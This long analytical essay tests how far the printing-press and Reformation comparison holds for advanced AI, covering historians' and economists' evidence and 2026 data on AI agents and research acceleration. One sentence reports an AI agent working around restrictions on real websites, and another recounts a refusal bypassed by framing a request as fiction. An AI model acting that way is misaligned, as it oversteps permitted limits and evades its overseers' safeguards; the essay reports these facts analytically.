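# How far the printing press and Reformation comparison holds for advanced AI

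## The comparison and the history it draws on

Writers on artificial intelligence often compare it to the printing press and the period of European history that followed. Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg of Mainz began to print with movable metal type, which made copying cheap. In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar who taught theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, wrote his Ninety-Five Theses against the sale of indulgences, certificates that promised the buyer less time in purgatory. The dispute grew into the Reformation, the break-up of Western Christianity into Catholic and Protestant churches. The Reformation was accompanied by the wars of religion, a series of European conflicts between about 1524 and 1648 in which the sides were largely divided by church. They ended with the Thirty Years' War, though some writers add the English Civil War of the 1640s. Europe eventually became richer and freer. The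 comparison applies this whole sequence to advanced AI, meaning the most capable systems now in use and the more capable ones likely to follow.

Written out, it is a chain of five steps:

1. Copying becomes cheap. Within half a century of Gutenberg's first press, printers had produced more books than scribes had in the previous thousand years, by the estimate in Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024).
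2. Dissent outruns the censors. Pope Leo X forbade unapproved books in 1515, and Luther's writings spread anyway.
3. A central authority loses its hold. By 1560 England, Scotland, Scandinavia and much of Germany had left the Roman church.
4. War follows. The wars killed millions, according to Origins' *Faith, History, and the City of God in the 21st Century*, a 2025 essay from Ohio State University. It puts the toll of the Thirty Years' War alone at up to a fifth of Europe's population, a share that fits the Holy Roman Empire better than the whole continent.
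5. A settlement brings net gains. Europe ends up with several churches living side by side, and with faster growth in knowledge and wealth.

Most writers use only part of the chain of events. The Brookings commentary focuses on censorship. It argues that Leo X targeted what the presses printed because he could not control the presses themselves, and that regulators who cannot recall thousands of freely available AI models should likewise supervise what the models do. It covers the later steps in one line, saying that new technology "produces upheaval long before it permits stability." The Origins essay follows the chain only as far as the killing.

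### From Gutenberg to Westphalia

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1450 | Gutenberg starts printing in Mainz; his Latin Bible follows around 1455 |
| 1517 | Luther sends the Ninety-Five Theses to the archbishop of Mainz on October 31 |
| 1521 | The pope excommunicates Luther and the emperor outlaws him |
| 1524–25 | German Peasants' War: peasants rise against their lords, citing scripture; Luther sides with the princes |
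| 1555 | Peace of Augsburg: princes of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German states, may choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for their lands |
| 1562–98 | French wars between Catholics and Huguenots (French Calvinists), until the Edict of Nantes grants the Huguenots limited toleration |
| 1618–48 | Thirty Years' War, ending in the Peace of Westphalia, which extends legal recognition in the Empire to Calvinists |

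Luther's Ninety-five Theses came 67 years after the first press, and the Peace of Westphalia came another 131 years later. The term "a settlement" covers several settlements, some of which did not last. The Peace of Augsburg broke down in 1618, and Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685.

### Large books, small books, pamphlets

The printing press had different effects in 1517 than in 1450 because printers had changed what they made and how they sold it. Ada Palmer, a historian of censorship and the book at the University of Chicago, describes the stages in *We are an information revolution species* (2023). Printers first made bulky Bibles. Some forty years later they were selling slim pocket books, and twenty years after that, riders were carrying pamphlets and news from city to city. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence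 was weird*, Palmer adds that printing did not cover its costs until the 1490s and kept causing new shocks in Europe for 150 years.

Andrew Pettegree, a historian of the early book trade at the University of St Andrews, explains the slow start in an interview excerpted in *The market for books (right after the invention of printing)* (2010). Scribes copied to order, while a printer had 300 identical copies to sell to people who did not yet know they wanted one. The printers who survived tended to have official customers, such as a town council or a local church, that paid for a whole edition at once. In the Low Countries, about 40 percent of the books published before 1600 would have taken less than two days to print.

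Pamphlets had the same advantage, and they sold to the public. In a later interview with the Christian website Desiring God, Pettegree said that a sixteen-page pamphlet needed two sheets of paper and about two days' work, and that the edition might sell out in the town where it was printed. A major Latin volume could take nine months to print and almost two years to earn back its costs. He also said that about 40 percent of everything printed before the Reformation was for the Church, including indulgence certificates, and that many of Luther's printers had earlier printed indulgences. Cheap copying therefore served the Church for two generations before it helped to break the Church's authority, which makes it hard to argue that the first step of the chain leads to the third by itself.

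Evidence contradicts some of the most quotable details in this history. In the podcast, Palmer says Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles, sold seven to the only people in town legally allowed to read one, and went bankrupt, as did the bank that seized his press. Pettegree, quoted by LISNews, agrees about the bankruptcy and thinks Gutenberg would probably have been fine had he stuck to little schoolbooks like the grammar he printed first. But White (2018), in *The Gutenberg Bible, 550 Years after Gutenberg*, cites a 1455 letter by the future Pope Pius II, who had heard in Frankfurt that the edition ran to 158 or even 180 copies and that they were selling quickly. White traces early copies from England to Hungary, most of them in monasteries and churches. Gutenberg's lender, Johann Fust, stayed in business and published another Bible with a partner in 1462. This evidence suggests that Gutenberg's trouble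 was a lawsuit over very large loans rather than a lack of buyers for the Bible.

Palmer's figure of seventeen days has a similar problem. Her essay says the Theses "were in print in London seventeen days after he released them in Wittenberg." In the podcast she makes the weaker claim that a printed pamphlet needed seventeen days to get from one city to the other. Pettegree describes Luther's works moving from Wittenberg to Leipzig and then to Augsburg, Nuremberg, Basel and Strasbourg; London is not on the route. According to *Sources for and against the Posting of the Ninety-Five Theses* (Leppin and Wengert, 2015), Luther sent the Theses to the archbishop on October 31 and to a fellow friar in Erfurt on November 11, and printers in Nuremberg and Basel had reprinted them by the end of the year. The earliest English trace cited in *Henry VIII Burns Luther's Books, 12 May 1521* (Meyer, 1958)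 is a letter of March 5, 1518, in which the scholar Erasmus sent the Theses from Louvain to Thomas More, 125 days after Luther's letter to the archbishop. The claim of a London printing in November 1517 is almost certainly a mistake, and may be a garbled form of Luther's recollection, in 1541, that the Theses went through all of Germany within two weeks.

The broader point about pamphlets still holds. In 1518 Luther followed the Latin Theses with a sermon on indulgences in plain German, only about 1,500 words long. Leppin and Wengert count more than twenty reprints.

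### Hammond's version: the English Civil War

Samuel Hammond, an economist, worked the comparison out at length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He begins with a thought experiment in which everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothing. Society relies on walls and clothing to block sight, and they would no longer do so. People could change their norms and give up on privacy, or they could adapt with lead underwear and thicker walls. The state could also ban the glasses and inspect everyone's face to enforce the ban. Hammond argues that people could not simply agree to leave the glasses alone, since each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do.

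The glasses in Hammond's analogy stand for AI, which draws signal out of noise, so that a person's walk identifies them like a fingerprint and a microphone can pick up what they type. Hammond expects this to be liberating in the long run but possibly oppressive in the short run, and his precedent is the English Civil War. He grants that the war's immediate causes were "complex and manifold," but sees disruptive technology as the large-scale cause. The press was two centuries old by then, but on his account the timing mattered because printed output was just taking off. Print made people aware of other allegiances and of neighbors who thought differently. Once press controls collapsed, religious radicals could find one another and organize against the established church, while Parliament was contesting the king's authority. The conflict escalated into mass violence and the execution of Charles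 I.

Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, after the English Civil War began in 1642. The controls actually lapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court of Star Chamber, and Parliament restored licensing in 1643. The earlier date helps his argument by placing the surge in printing before the war. But the controls fell because king and Parliament were already at odds, so some of the printing was a product of the crisis he uses it to explain.

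Hammond then turns to the future, arguing that few people will misuse AI badly, but that those few can bring about rules for everyone. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, and the security measures that followed remained after the fear had faded. An airport can impose such rules because it controls who comes in, which a park or a small shop cannot do. If AI creates dangers everywhere, more and more shared places will have to operate like airports, and Hammond concludes that liberal democracy stands "on a knife edge" between two outcomes. One is an AI Leviathan, a surveillance state of global reach. (The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651, with the English Civil War fresh in mind, that people need a sovereign with overwhelming power to keep them from fighting one another.) In the other, the state fails to adapt and collapses, and new organizations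 built around AI take over its functions, including security, for those who opt in.

The precedent gives Hammond a reason to expect upheaval, but neither of his two outcomes follows from it. England passed through a republic and military rule, restored its monarchy in 1660, and by 1689 had a crown that governed under Parliament. Hammond's outcomes rest on a separate argument about cheap surveillance and rare but dangerous misuse, which does not depend on the history of printing. He does not want a pause in AI development. He says the accelerationists, who want AI built and released quickly, have the long view of history on their side, but he worries about what happens on the way.

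### Palmer's version: a normal state of affairs

Palmer starts from the same resemblance but reaches a much calmer conclusion. For about twenty generations, she writes, people have lived through one new information technology after another, from better paper to television, and "information revolutions are the normal state of human life." Each took away some people's livelihoods. Scribes, quill-makers and typists all needed help, and the harm depended on whether they got it. When spreadsheets cut weeks of accounting work to seconds, accountants learned to use them and did more. She compares the situation with AI to a precious elixir leaking from a cracked cup, where the remedy is to mend the cup. In her view "policy is everything," and governments should fix copyright, which mostly serves large companies and kept artists poor even before AI.

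She treats fake news the same way. Shakespeare feared it in 1600, and newspaper readers in 1835 read headlines about men on the moon. Old propaganda looks clumsy now because people learned to see through it, and she expects them to learn again. Her evidence that AI was already going well is weaker. GPT-3.5 wrote her a speech in favor of taking the vote from the poor, while GPT-4 refused until she said the speech was for the villain of a play.

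Palmer's essay lists the Reformation among the great "leaps in freedom and democracy" but leaves out the wars, remarking only that parts of the print revolution were terrifying, so its account is calmer than the history. Her remedies also need governments able to carry them out, and Hammond's concern is that those governments may fail. But both treat AI as an information technology that people use to see, copy and express more. Palmer goes further in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, where she counts today's language models as one more application of a single computer revolution, much as the pamphlet was one more use of the press.

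### Testing the analogy

Hammond and Palmer can draw opposite lessons from the same resemblance because a resemblance alone is not enough to predict an outcome. The shared feature also has to be a cause of that outcome. If two ships are painted green and one sinks, the owner of the other has learned nothing from the matching paint. But if the first ship sank because of a cracked hull and the second has the same crack, its owner should worry.

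The philosopher of science Mary Hesse put this on a proper footing in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She distinguished horizontal relations, which are likenesses between two cases (sound echoes, light reflects), from vertical relations, which connect the features within one case. An analogy supports a prediction only if the vertical relation is causal, so that the shared feature helped to produce the result. The two cases must also not differ in anything essential to that causal link. Most of what people say about AI and the press is horizontal: both make something cheap that used to be expensive, and both spread faster than anyone can license them. To get from there to a forecast of war, or of eventual peace and plenty, takes three inferences:

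1. Printing caused the wars. If princes and dynasties would have fought much the same wars without it, then cheap copying is closer to the paint than to the crack, and Hammond's precedent loses most of its force.
2. AI resembles printing in the respect that mattered. A press never chose what to print, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the comparison on the ground that AI is an agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal.
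3. A society that came through the first upheaval can expect to come through the second. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that printing was worth its cost, but even if he is right, it takes a further step to get from one good outcome to the next. Palmer takes that step when she reasons that people have always learned to cope with new media and so will cope with this one.

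## How much of the wars of religion printing explains

The claim that printing caused the wars of religion combines two claims, that printing caused the Reformation and that the Reformation caused the wars, and each needs its own evidence. Economists have measured the link between printing and the Reformation in some detail, but the claim that the Reformation caused the wars rests mostly on historians' judgment.

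### From printing to the Reformation

Historians argued for decades over the link between printing and the Reformation before anyone tested it statistically. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin made large claims for printing in *The Coming of the Book* (1958), but called it "ridiculous" to think that the press had produced the Reformation. Robert Scribner thought that Luther's ideas spread mostly by ear, through sermons, conversation and reading aloud. Jared Rubin, an economist at Chapman University, tested the link in a 2011 working paper, *Printing and Protestants*. He collected data on 756 cities in Central and Western Europe, 178 of which had at least one press by 1500, and examined whether the cities with presses were more likely to turn Protestant.

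Before adjusting for other differences, cities with an early press were slightly less likely to be Protestant by 1600, at 30 percent against 35 percent of other cities. But printers had settled where the customers were, in large towns, university towns and bishops' seats, and cities with a bishop tended to stay Catholic. Rubin could adjust for recorded differences such as population, self-government and distance from Wittenberg, but not for how many people in each city could read before printing arrived, because nobody had recorded it.

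To get around this, Rubin used distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's former assistants and partners kept the method for casting metal type secret and carried it outward from the city. Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 13 percentage points. If nearness to Mainz affected a city's religion only by bringing it a press, any extra Protestantism near Mainz must be due to presses. So Rubin predicted each city's chance of having a press from its distance and other features, and checked whether cities with a higher predicted chance were more often Protestant.

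| Year | Effect of an early press on the chance of being Protestant, allowing for recorded differences | The same effect, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 0.1 points (no different from zero) | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The published article, Rubin (2014), puts the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more. Rubin reads the decline over the century as a sign that printing mattered most while the ideas were new, and that politics and the Catholic recovery mattered more later. The estimates are large but fragile. For 1530, the whole effect comes from the correction for distance. When Rubin tried another statistical model in the working paper, the figure for 1600 was negative, though not reliably different from zero. The estimates also leave out England, Scandinavia, Spain and Italy, where the sampled cities within each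 were either all Protestant or all Catholic. In several of those countries a king had decided for everybody, and a comparison between cities cannot measure any influence printing had on his decision.

Qiyi Charlotte Zhao, an economist at Stanford, doubts the distance method altogether. In *Rethinking "Distance From"* (2023), Zhao points out that presses were running in more than 120 cities by 1480, so distance from Mainz should hardly have held anyone back by 1500. Measuring distance from a single city can also easily produce false patterns. Davide Cantoni's *Adopting a New Religion* (2012) had found that closeness to Wittenberg predicted Protestantism in German cities. Zhao reran that analysis with 25 other places in place of Wittenberg, and closeness to 24 of them, including Rome and Vienna, also predicted Protestantism. Zhao did not run these tests on Rubin's figures, and Rubin allows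 for region, which should remove some of the false pattern. The tests are still reason enough to treat the 52 points as evidence of the effect's direction and to put little weight on its size.

Any comparison between cities with and without a press has a problem, because cities without one still had pamphlets, and preachers who had read them. Zhao's sample contains 904 editions of Luther's pamphlets from 1517 to 1530, printed in 31 cities. Nearly half of the editions were printed more than 400 kilometers from Wittenberg. Most titles printed in several cities appeared both within and beyond that distance, usually within the same year. Print had reached the whole Empire before any territory officially changed its church, around 1525. Rubin's method measures the advantage of having a press in town, but it can't be used to estimate what would have happened with no presses anywhere, which the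 comparison with AI depends on.

The effect of a press also depended on how much competition it faced locally. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold found in *Media, markets and institutional change* (2015) that printers produced more Protestant material in towns where more firms were competing in 1517. Books were expensive to move, so printers sold mainly to their own town, and many towns had only one printer. Dittmar and Seabold explain in LSE Business Review that local book prices fell by 25 percent when another firm opened, and that printers who could not compete on price looked for something different to sell. Competition might simply have been a sign that a town was open-minded. To rule that out, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers in *New media and competition* (2019), since these changed the local market for reasons unrelated to Luther, and they found that the relationship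 held.

The Reformation also depended on rulers deciding to break with Rome, and Cantoni doubts that access to Luther's ideas made much difference to that decision. A prince who turned Protestant risked attack by the emperor's army, and a neighbor who had already converted was both an ally and a model to copy. Princes and town councils that converted could also seize Church property. Cologne printed more books than any other German-speaking city in the 1470s and 1480s, yet it stayed Catholic, as did Mainz. The Reformation also changed printing, and Binzel, Link and Ramachandran credit it with a decisive part in turning the Empire's printers from Latin to the vernacular. Printing very probably helped the Reformation spread and survive, but nobody has shown by how much.

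### What a press does by itself

An older argument is about whether a press changes anything by itself. Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), started from the fact that printers could cheaply make many nearly identical copies. She called the result typographical fixity. Scholars in different cities could consult the same page, correct it and build on it, whereas each hand-made copy had added its own mistakes. Her evidence included the errata lists in books by Erasmus, which would have been useless if every copy had contained different errors. Eisenstein concluded that this one property of print had transformed both religion and science.

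The historian Adrian Johns answered in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. Authors and printers had to make them trustworthy, and often failed. The Austin Chronicle's review of the book gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who controlled the writing, printing and distribution of his observations and delivered them by hand. Johns (2006) later wrote that newer histories treat uniformity and accessibility as achievements of the people who used the press. According to the literary scholar Peter Stallybrass, most specialists think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis. But Johns himself complained in 2006 that nobody had yet written a synthesis to rival hers.

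Their dispute matters less for the Reformation than for science. A pamphlet against the pope had to be cheap and quick to produce, but it could be effective without being accurate. According to Zhao, printers often put a false place of publication on the cover, and so many named Wittenberg that the surviving records exaggerate the town's output. That fits Johns's picture of an untrustworthy trade, but the pamphlets still spread Luther's message.

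Sonja Drimmer, a historian of art and the book, objects to the popular version of Eisenstein's thesis, which AI companies and their supporters like to repeat. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025) argues that if "the printing press" means mechanical copying, ancient Mesopotamian cylinder seals did that thousands of years earlier. If it means Gutenberg's machine, that also needed paper, roads, boats and people who could already read, since no German businessman would have invested a fortune in a product without a market. She adds that making a commodity affordable to more people is not democracy. Drimmer is right about the slogan, but her list of conditions does not make the press unimportant. Europe already had paper, roads and readers in 1400, but it produced nothing like the ten million pamphlets usually estimated for 1518 to 1530.

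### From the Reformation to war

The wars had other causes. The political scientist Daniel Nexon emphasizes how rulers held their lands. Charles V was king in Spain, lord of the Netherlands and emperor in Germany, and he ruled each under a separate bargain. Revolts over taxes and privileges were common in such composite states, but they usually stayed local, and a ruler could use money and troops from one territory against another. In *The Struggle for Power in Early Modern Europe* (2009), Nexon argues that the new churches changed this by connecting people across territories and social classes. In the Dutch revolt against Spain, nobles defending old privileges were on the same side as Calvinist townspeople, who had supporters in England, France and Germany. In this explanation, the Reformation was still a cause of the wars, but only because these states were already hard to hold together.

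The historian Peter Wilson gives religion a smaller part in the Thirty Years' War. His *Europe's Tragedy* (2009) treats the war as a struggle over the Empire's constitution, meaning how far the emperor's power reached and which rights the princes could defend against him. The Peace of Augsburg had prevented a general war in Germany for 63 years, which is hard to explain if Catholics and Protestants could not live together. The two sides also did not divide strictly by church. Lutheran Saxony helped the Catholic emperor put down the revolt in Bohemia that began the war, and from 1631 Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the emperor.

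The economist Murat Iyigun compiled data on conflicts from 1401 to 1700 for *Luther and Suleyman* (2008) and found that Catholics and Protestants fought each other less when Ottoman armies were active in Europe. Charles V needed the Protestant princes' money and soldiers against the sultan, so he put off confronting them. He attacked them in 1546, after a truce with the Ottomans, and by then they had had a generation to organize. Rubin thinks this complements his own thesis, since the Ottoman threat helps explain when the Reformation succeeded and the press helps explain where.

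In *Global Crisis* (2013), Geoffrey Parker connects the wars and revolts of the mid-seventeenth century with unusual cold and failed harvests, and argues that rulers made the crisis worse by continuing to tax and fight. He draws on evidence from well outside Christendom. In China, which no Reformation had divided, the Ming dynasty fell amid famine and rebellion in 1644, four years before the Peace of Westphalia. Bad harvests explain the earlier wars of religion less well, but they make it harder to blame the length and cruelty of the Thirty Years' War on theology.

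The theologian William Cavanaugh goes furthest and rejects the category of "religious war". *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009) collects cases of Catholics fighting Catholics and of alliances between Catholics and Protestants, and argues that people in the sixteenth century did not separate religion from politics as the term implies. In his view, the story that the modern state had to pacify religious fanatics makes the state look good, though its growth was itself a cause of the fighting.

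Cavanaugh's cases show that belief did not determine everything, but it could still have determined a great deal. In the St. Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, Parisians chose which neighbors to kill by their religion. Rulers also sometimes acted on belief even when it did them great harm. Emperor Ferdinand II was winning the Thirty Years' War in 1629 when he used his advantage to order Protestants to return Church lands they had taken since 1552. The edict alarmed even the Protestant princes who had supported him, and two years later Saxony was fighting on the Swedish side. Rulers can settle a dispute over a province by dividing it or paying for it, but it is much harder to compromise on whether the Mass is a sacrament or idolatry.

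Print sometimes hardened these positions. One night in October 1534, French Protestants put up printed posters in Paris and several other towns attacking the Mass, reportedly including one on the door of the king's bedchamber. Francis I, who had been fairly tolerant of reformers, then began burning them. Without a press, the protesters could hardly have posted their attack in so many places at once. The evidence therefore suggests that printing played a real part in the wars, mostly by helping to create two organized sides, but that most of the decisions to fight were made by people who had armies and other reasons to use them.

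### War without the press, and the press without a Reformation

Bohemia had a religious revolt and a war before the printing press existed. In 1415 the Council of Constance burned the Prague preacher Jan Hus as a heretic. Four years later a crowd of his followers threw members of a Prague town council out of a window, and much of the country rose. The Hussites beat one crusading army after another until 1434, when the moderates among them joined with Catholics to destroy the radicals. Two years later the Church allowed the moderates to take wine as well as bread at communion. Bohemia had therefore gone through dissent, a break with Rome, war and a settlement about fourteen years before Gutenberg began printing in Mainz.

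However, the Hussite church took root only in Bohemia and Moravia, even though Hussite armies raided deep into Germany. Luther's church spread across half of Europe. The press is an obvious explanation for the difference, and the rapid spread of pamphlets in the 1520s supports it. Language is another, since Hus's followers preached largely in Czech while Luther wrote for the far larger number of people who spoke German, and this one comparison can't show how much each factor mattered.

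China and Korea had printing but no Reformation. People in China were printing from carved wooden blocks by the eighth century, and Bi Sheng made movable type out of baked clay in the 1040s. The oldest surviving book printed with movable metal type was made in Korea in 1377. Neither country had a single church that claimed control over salvation, or a patchwork of princes and self-governing cities where a heretic could find protection. The Korean court cast most of the country's type and printed small editions for officials. Chinese commercial printers sold many books to candidates for the civil service examinations, who all studied the same approved classics, so print there did much to support the existing order.

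By the 1840s, China had been printing for more than a thousand years. In that decade Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the imperial civil service examinations several times, found a new faith in a printed Christian tract. The Taiping rebellion he led from 1850 killed perhaps twenty million people.

So printing was neither necessary nor sufficient for a religious war, but it could still have been a cause. Smoking causes most cases of lung cancer, even though many patients never smoked and most smokers never get the disease.

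### Witch-hunting manuals

Researchers have tried to measure directly how much print contributed to one kind of violence, the witch hunts. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. The best-known manual was the *Malleus Maleficarum* by the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, which described witches as a satanic conspiracy and told judges how to interrogate and convict them. *The book that taught us to think of witches as women* (Millar and Spinks, 2026) says that Kramer wrote the manual in fury after a trial failed in 1485, and that it fueled 150 years of hunts.

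Kerice Doten-Snitker and colleagues tested the manual's influence on 553 Central European cities, about a quarter of which ever held a witch trial. They found 28 editions of the *Malleus*, printed in nine cities. A city's odds of holding its first trial were about 30 percent higher when nearly three editions had appeared in the previous decade than when one had. The effect took time to appear, and the researchers call it modest. But the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that became more common in the same decades would produce the same result. Distance from the towns that printed the book does vary between cities, but it made no difference to the odds of a first trial.

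Other conditions mattered more. Trials nearby made a city more likely to hold trials itself. Although all the cities could buy the same manual, self-governing imperial cities had almost six times the odds of holding trials that other cities had, while members of the Hanseatic League, the northern trading alliance, had 82 percent lower odds.

In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari draws heavily on the witch hunts to argue against the idea that a freer flow of information leads people toward the truth. He points out that the *Malleus* sold well, while Copernicus's book on the motion of the planets failed to sell out its first printing of 400 copies. The witch hunts support that narrow point, but they are only weak evidence of how much killing print caused.

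### Conditions to look for today

If printing was one of several causes of the wars of religion, anyone who predicts a similar upheaval from AI needs to identify equivalents of the other causes and show that they are present. In Germany, those causes included an authority with a monopoly it could not enforce, armed princes who stood to gain by defecting from it, and an outside enemy who kept the emperor busy. Hammond's English example also involved a king and a Parliament that were already at odds.

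How well the precedent applies to AI depends partly on the structure of the industry, which people can check. Luther did best where several printers competed for the same customers, but Dittmar and Seabold note that economic power over today's leading technologies is concentrated. If a few companies agreed on what their systems may produce, they could stop a dissenter like Luther, which Leo X could not do. If capable models are freely available, dissenters can go elsewhere, as they did in Strasbourg and Nuremberg, and the precedent becomes more relevant.

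## AI acts as well as transmits, and it develops faster

Harari rejects the comparison with printing because he regards AI as an agent. "You invent a printing press, you decide what to print," he says in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels, whereas an AI system starts to make such decisions itself, and may eventually decide which new AI systems to develop. He told Bruce Edwards, in *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), that AI is also the first technology to create new ideas, and that it might invent financial products no human being could understand. (Eisenstein called the press an "agent of change", but she meant that it had large effects, not that it chose anything.)

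In a January 2026 talk at Davos, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari used a different precedent, the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries stayed and took the country. Historians treat much of the story as legend, but it includes a hired force with aims of its own, which the history of printing lacks.

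Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues take the opposite view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025). They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know and drops most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text by estimating which words are likely to follow which, and can then summarize, translate or recast what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial agent is possible in principle, but they deny that large models are agents or that making them bigger will turn them into agents.

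Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four, restated the argument in May 2026. They call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and point out that people have long talked about markets and states as if these had minds. But they compare AI with bureaucracies, which make decisions, as a printing press does not. A tax office decides who owes what, sometimes with results that no single official intended. If AI is like a tax office, it already does more than pass on what people have said.

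Anoush Margaryan of Copenhagen Business School replied to Harari directly in *AI is not an agent* (2025), arguing that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, which machines currently cannot do. Margaryan also warns that treating machines as agents gives power to the people who design and control them. That warning is reasonable whichever side is right. But the dispute is partly about the word "agent", because a system that chooses its own actions can do damage even if it doesn't intend or reflect on anything.

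### The evidence from late 2026

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how far quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones. Its research system, which ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). A proof-checking program has certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, writes that human experts have gone through and understood it.

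Nobody had this proof before, so the model cannot have been passing it on. A defender of Farrell and colleagues could answer that the model recombined known techniques, but most human proofs do that too. Harari therefore has the stronger argument about invention. The proof is weaker evidence that AI makes decisions, because people chose the conjecture and started the run.

Longer tasks provide better evidence that AI acts as well as transmits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that it measures length because agents struggled more with stringing many steps together than with the skills for any single step. The longest horizon was then about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant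 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers. To finish a task that long, a system has to choose many actions that nobody specified, notice when one has failed and try something else.

Ordinary work is harder for agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 percent, and notes that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated. By METR's definition, these figures imply a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of the 27 hours. Agents also do things nobody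 asked for. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

AI's judgment is further behind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. METR does rate newer models "borderline above the bar", where those of a year earlier were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. People also still set the goals. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI wrote that its staff choose the research priorities, judge the results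 and decide whether to deploy a system. Today's agents mostly choose how to pursue goals that people give them. They have much less autonomy than Harari describes, though more than a printing press, which made no choices.

### One system, two roles

More than a billion people use AI. When they ask it to explain a lease or translate a letter, Farrell and colleagues describe the technology fairly well. The same model becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal, a computer and several hours. The two roles would affect the five steps from cheap copying to settlement in different ways:

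| Step | AI as a medium | AI as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying becomes cheap | Writing and translating become cheap too | Some skilled work becomes cheap |
| 2. Dissent outruns the censors | Dissenters can produce more material, unless the companies that run the models refuse them | A censor can have every message read, which Leo X could not |
| 3. Authority loses its hold | People can get answers without going to an expert or official | A ruler may need fewer officials, and so less cooperation |
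| 4. War | Propaganda helps each side to organize | Systems can carry out attacks themselves |
| 5. Settlement | Readers may learn to discount falsehoods, as Palmer expects | The parties have to restrain their systems as well as their people |

As a medium, AI might even hinder a second Reformation. Competition between printers helped Luther, but Farrell and colleagues point out that large models are most accurate about what is most common in their training data, which could make culture more uniform. To counter this, they suggest building several models with different perspectives and having them debate.

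AI's role as an agent makes the largest difference at the fourth step. A pamphlet in the 1520s could lead to physical harm only by persuading someone with a weapon to act. An AI agent that can break into computers or steer a drone can do harm without persuading anyone, either because an operator gives it the task or because of a mistake. We can learn little about this kind of harm from the history of printing.

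### Presses did not design better presses

AI's agency also helps explain why it changes faster than printing did. The wooden hand press changed so little in 350 years that one of Gutenberg's workmen could probably have operated a press of 1790. Iron presses arrived around 1800, and *The Times* of London began printing by steam in 1814. Printed books contributed to better presses by helping engineers learn from one another, but people had to make the improvements, and that took many generations.

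The loop is much shorter in AI research. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led about 26 percent of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to an index the company introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work ran entirely without people, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), and a separate copy of Claude did the rating, which is a reason for some caution about the figures.

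Anthropic also let METR look inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of improvement at roughly twice the historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. On clearly defined tasks, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust much of it without being able to check.

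Kinniment and colleagues find that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows roughly tenfold in a year. That is a large change in what the technology can do in a single year, although the trend shouldn't be extended over the 67 years between Gutenberg's first press and the Ninety-Five Theses, since that would produce about 223 doublings.

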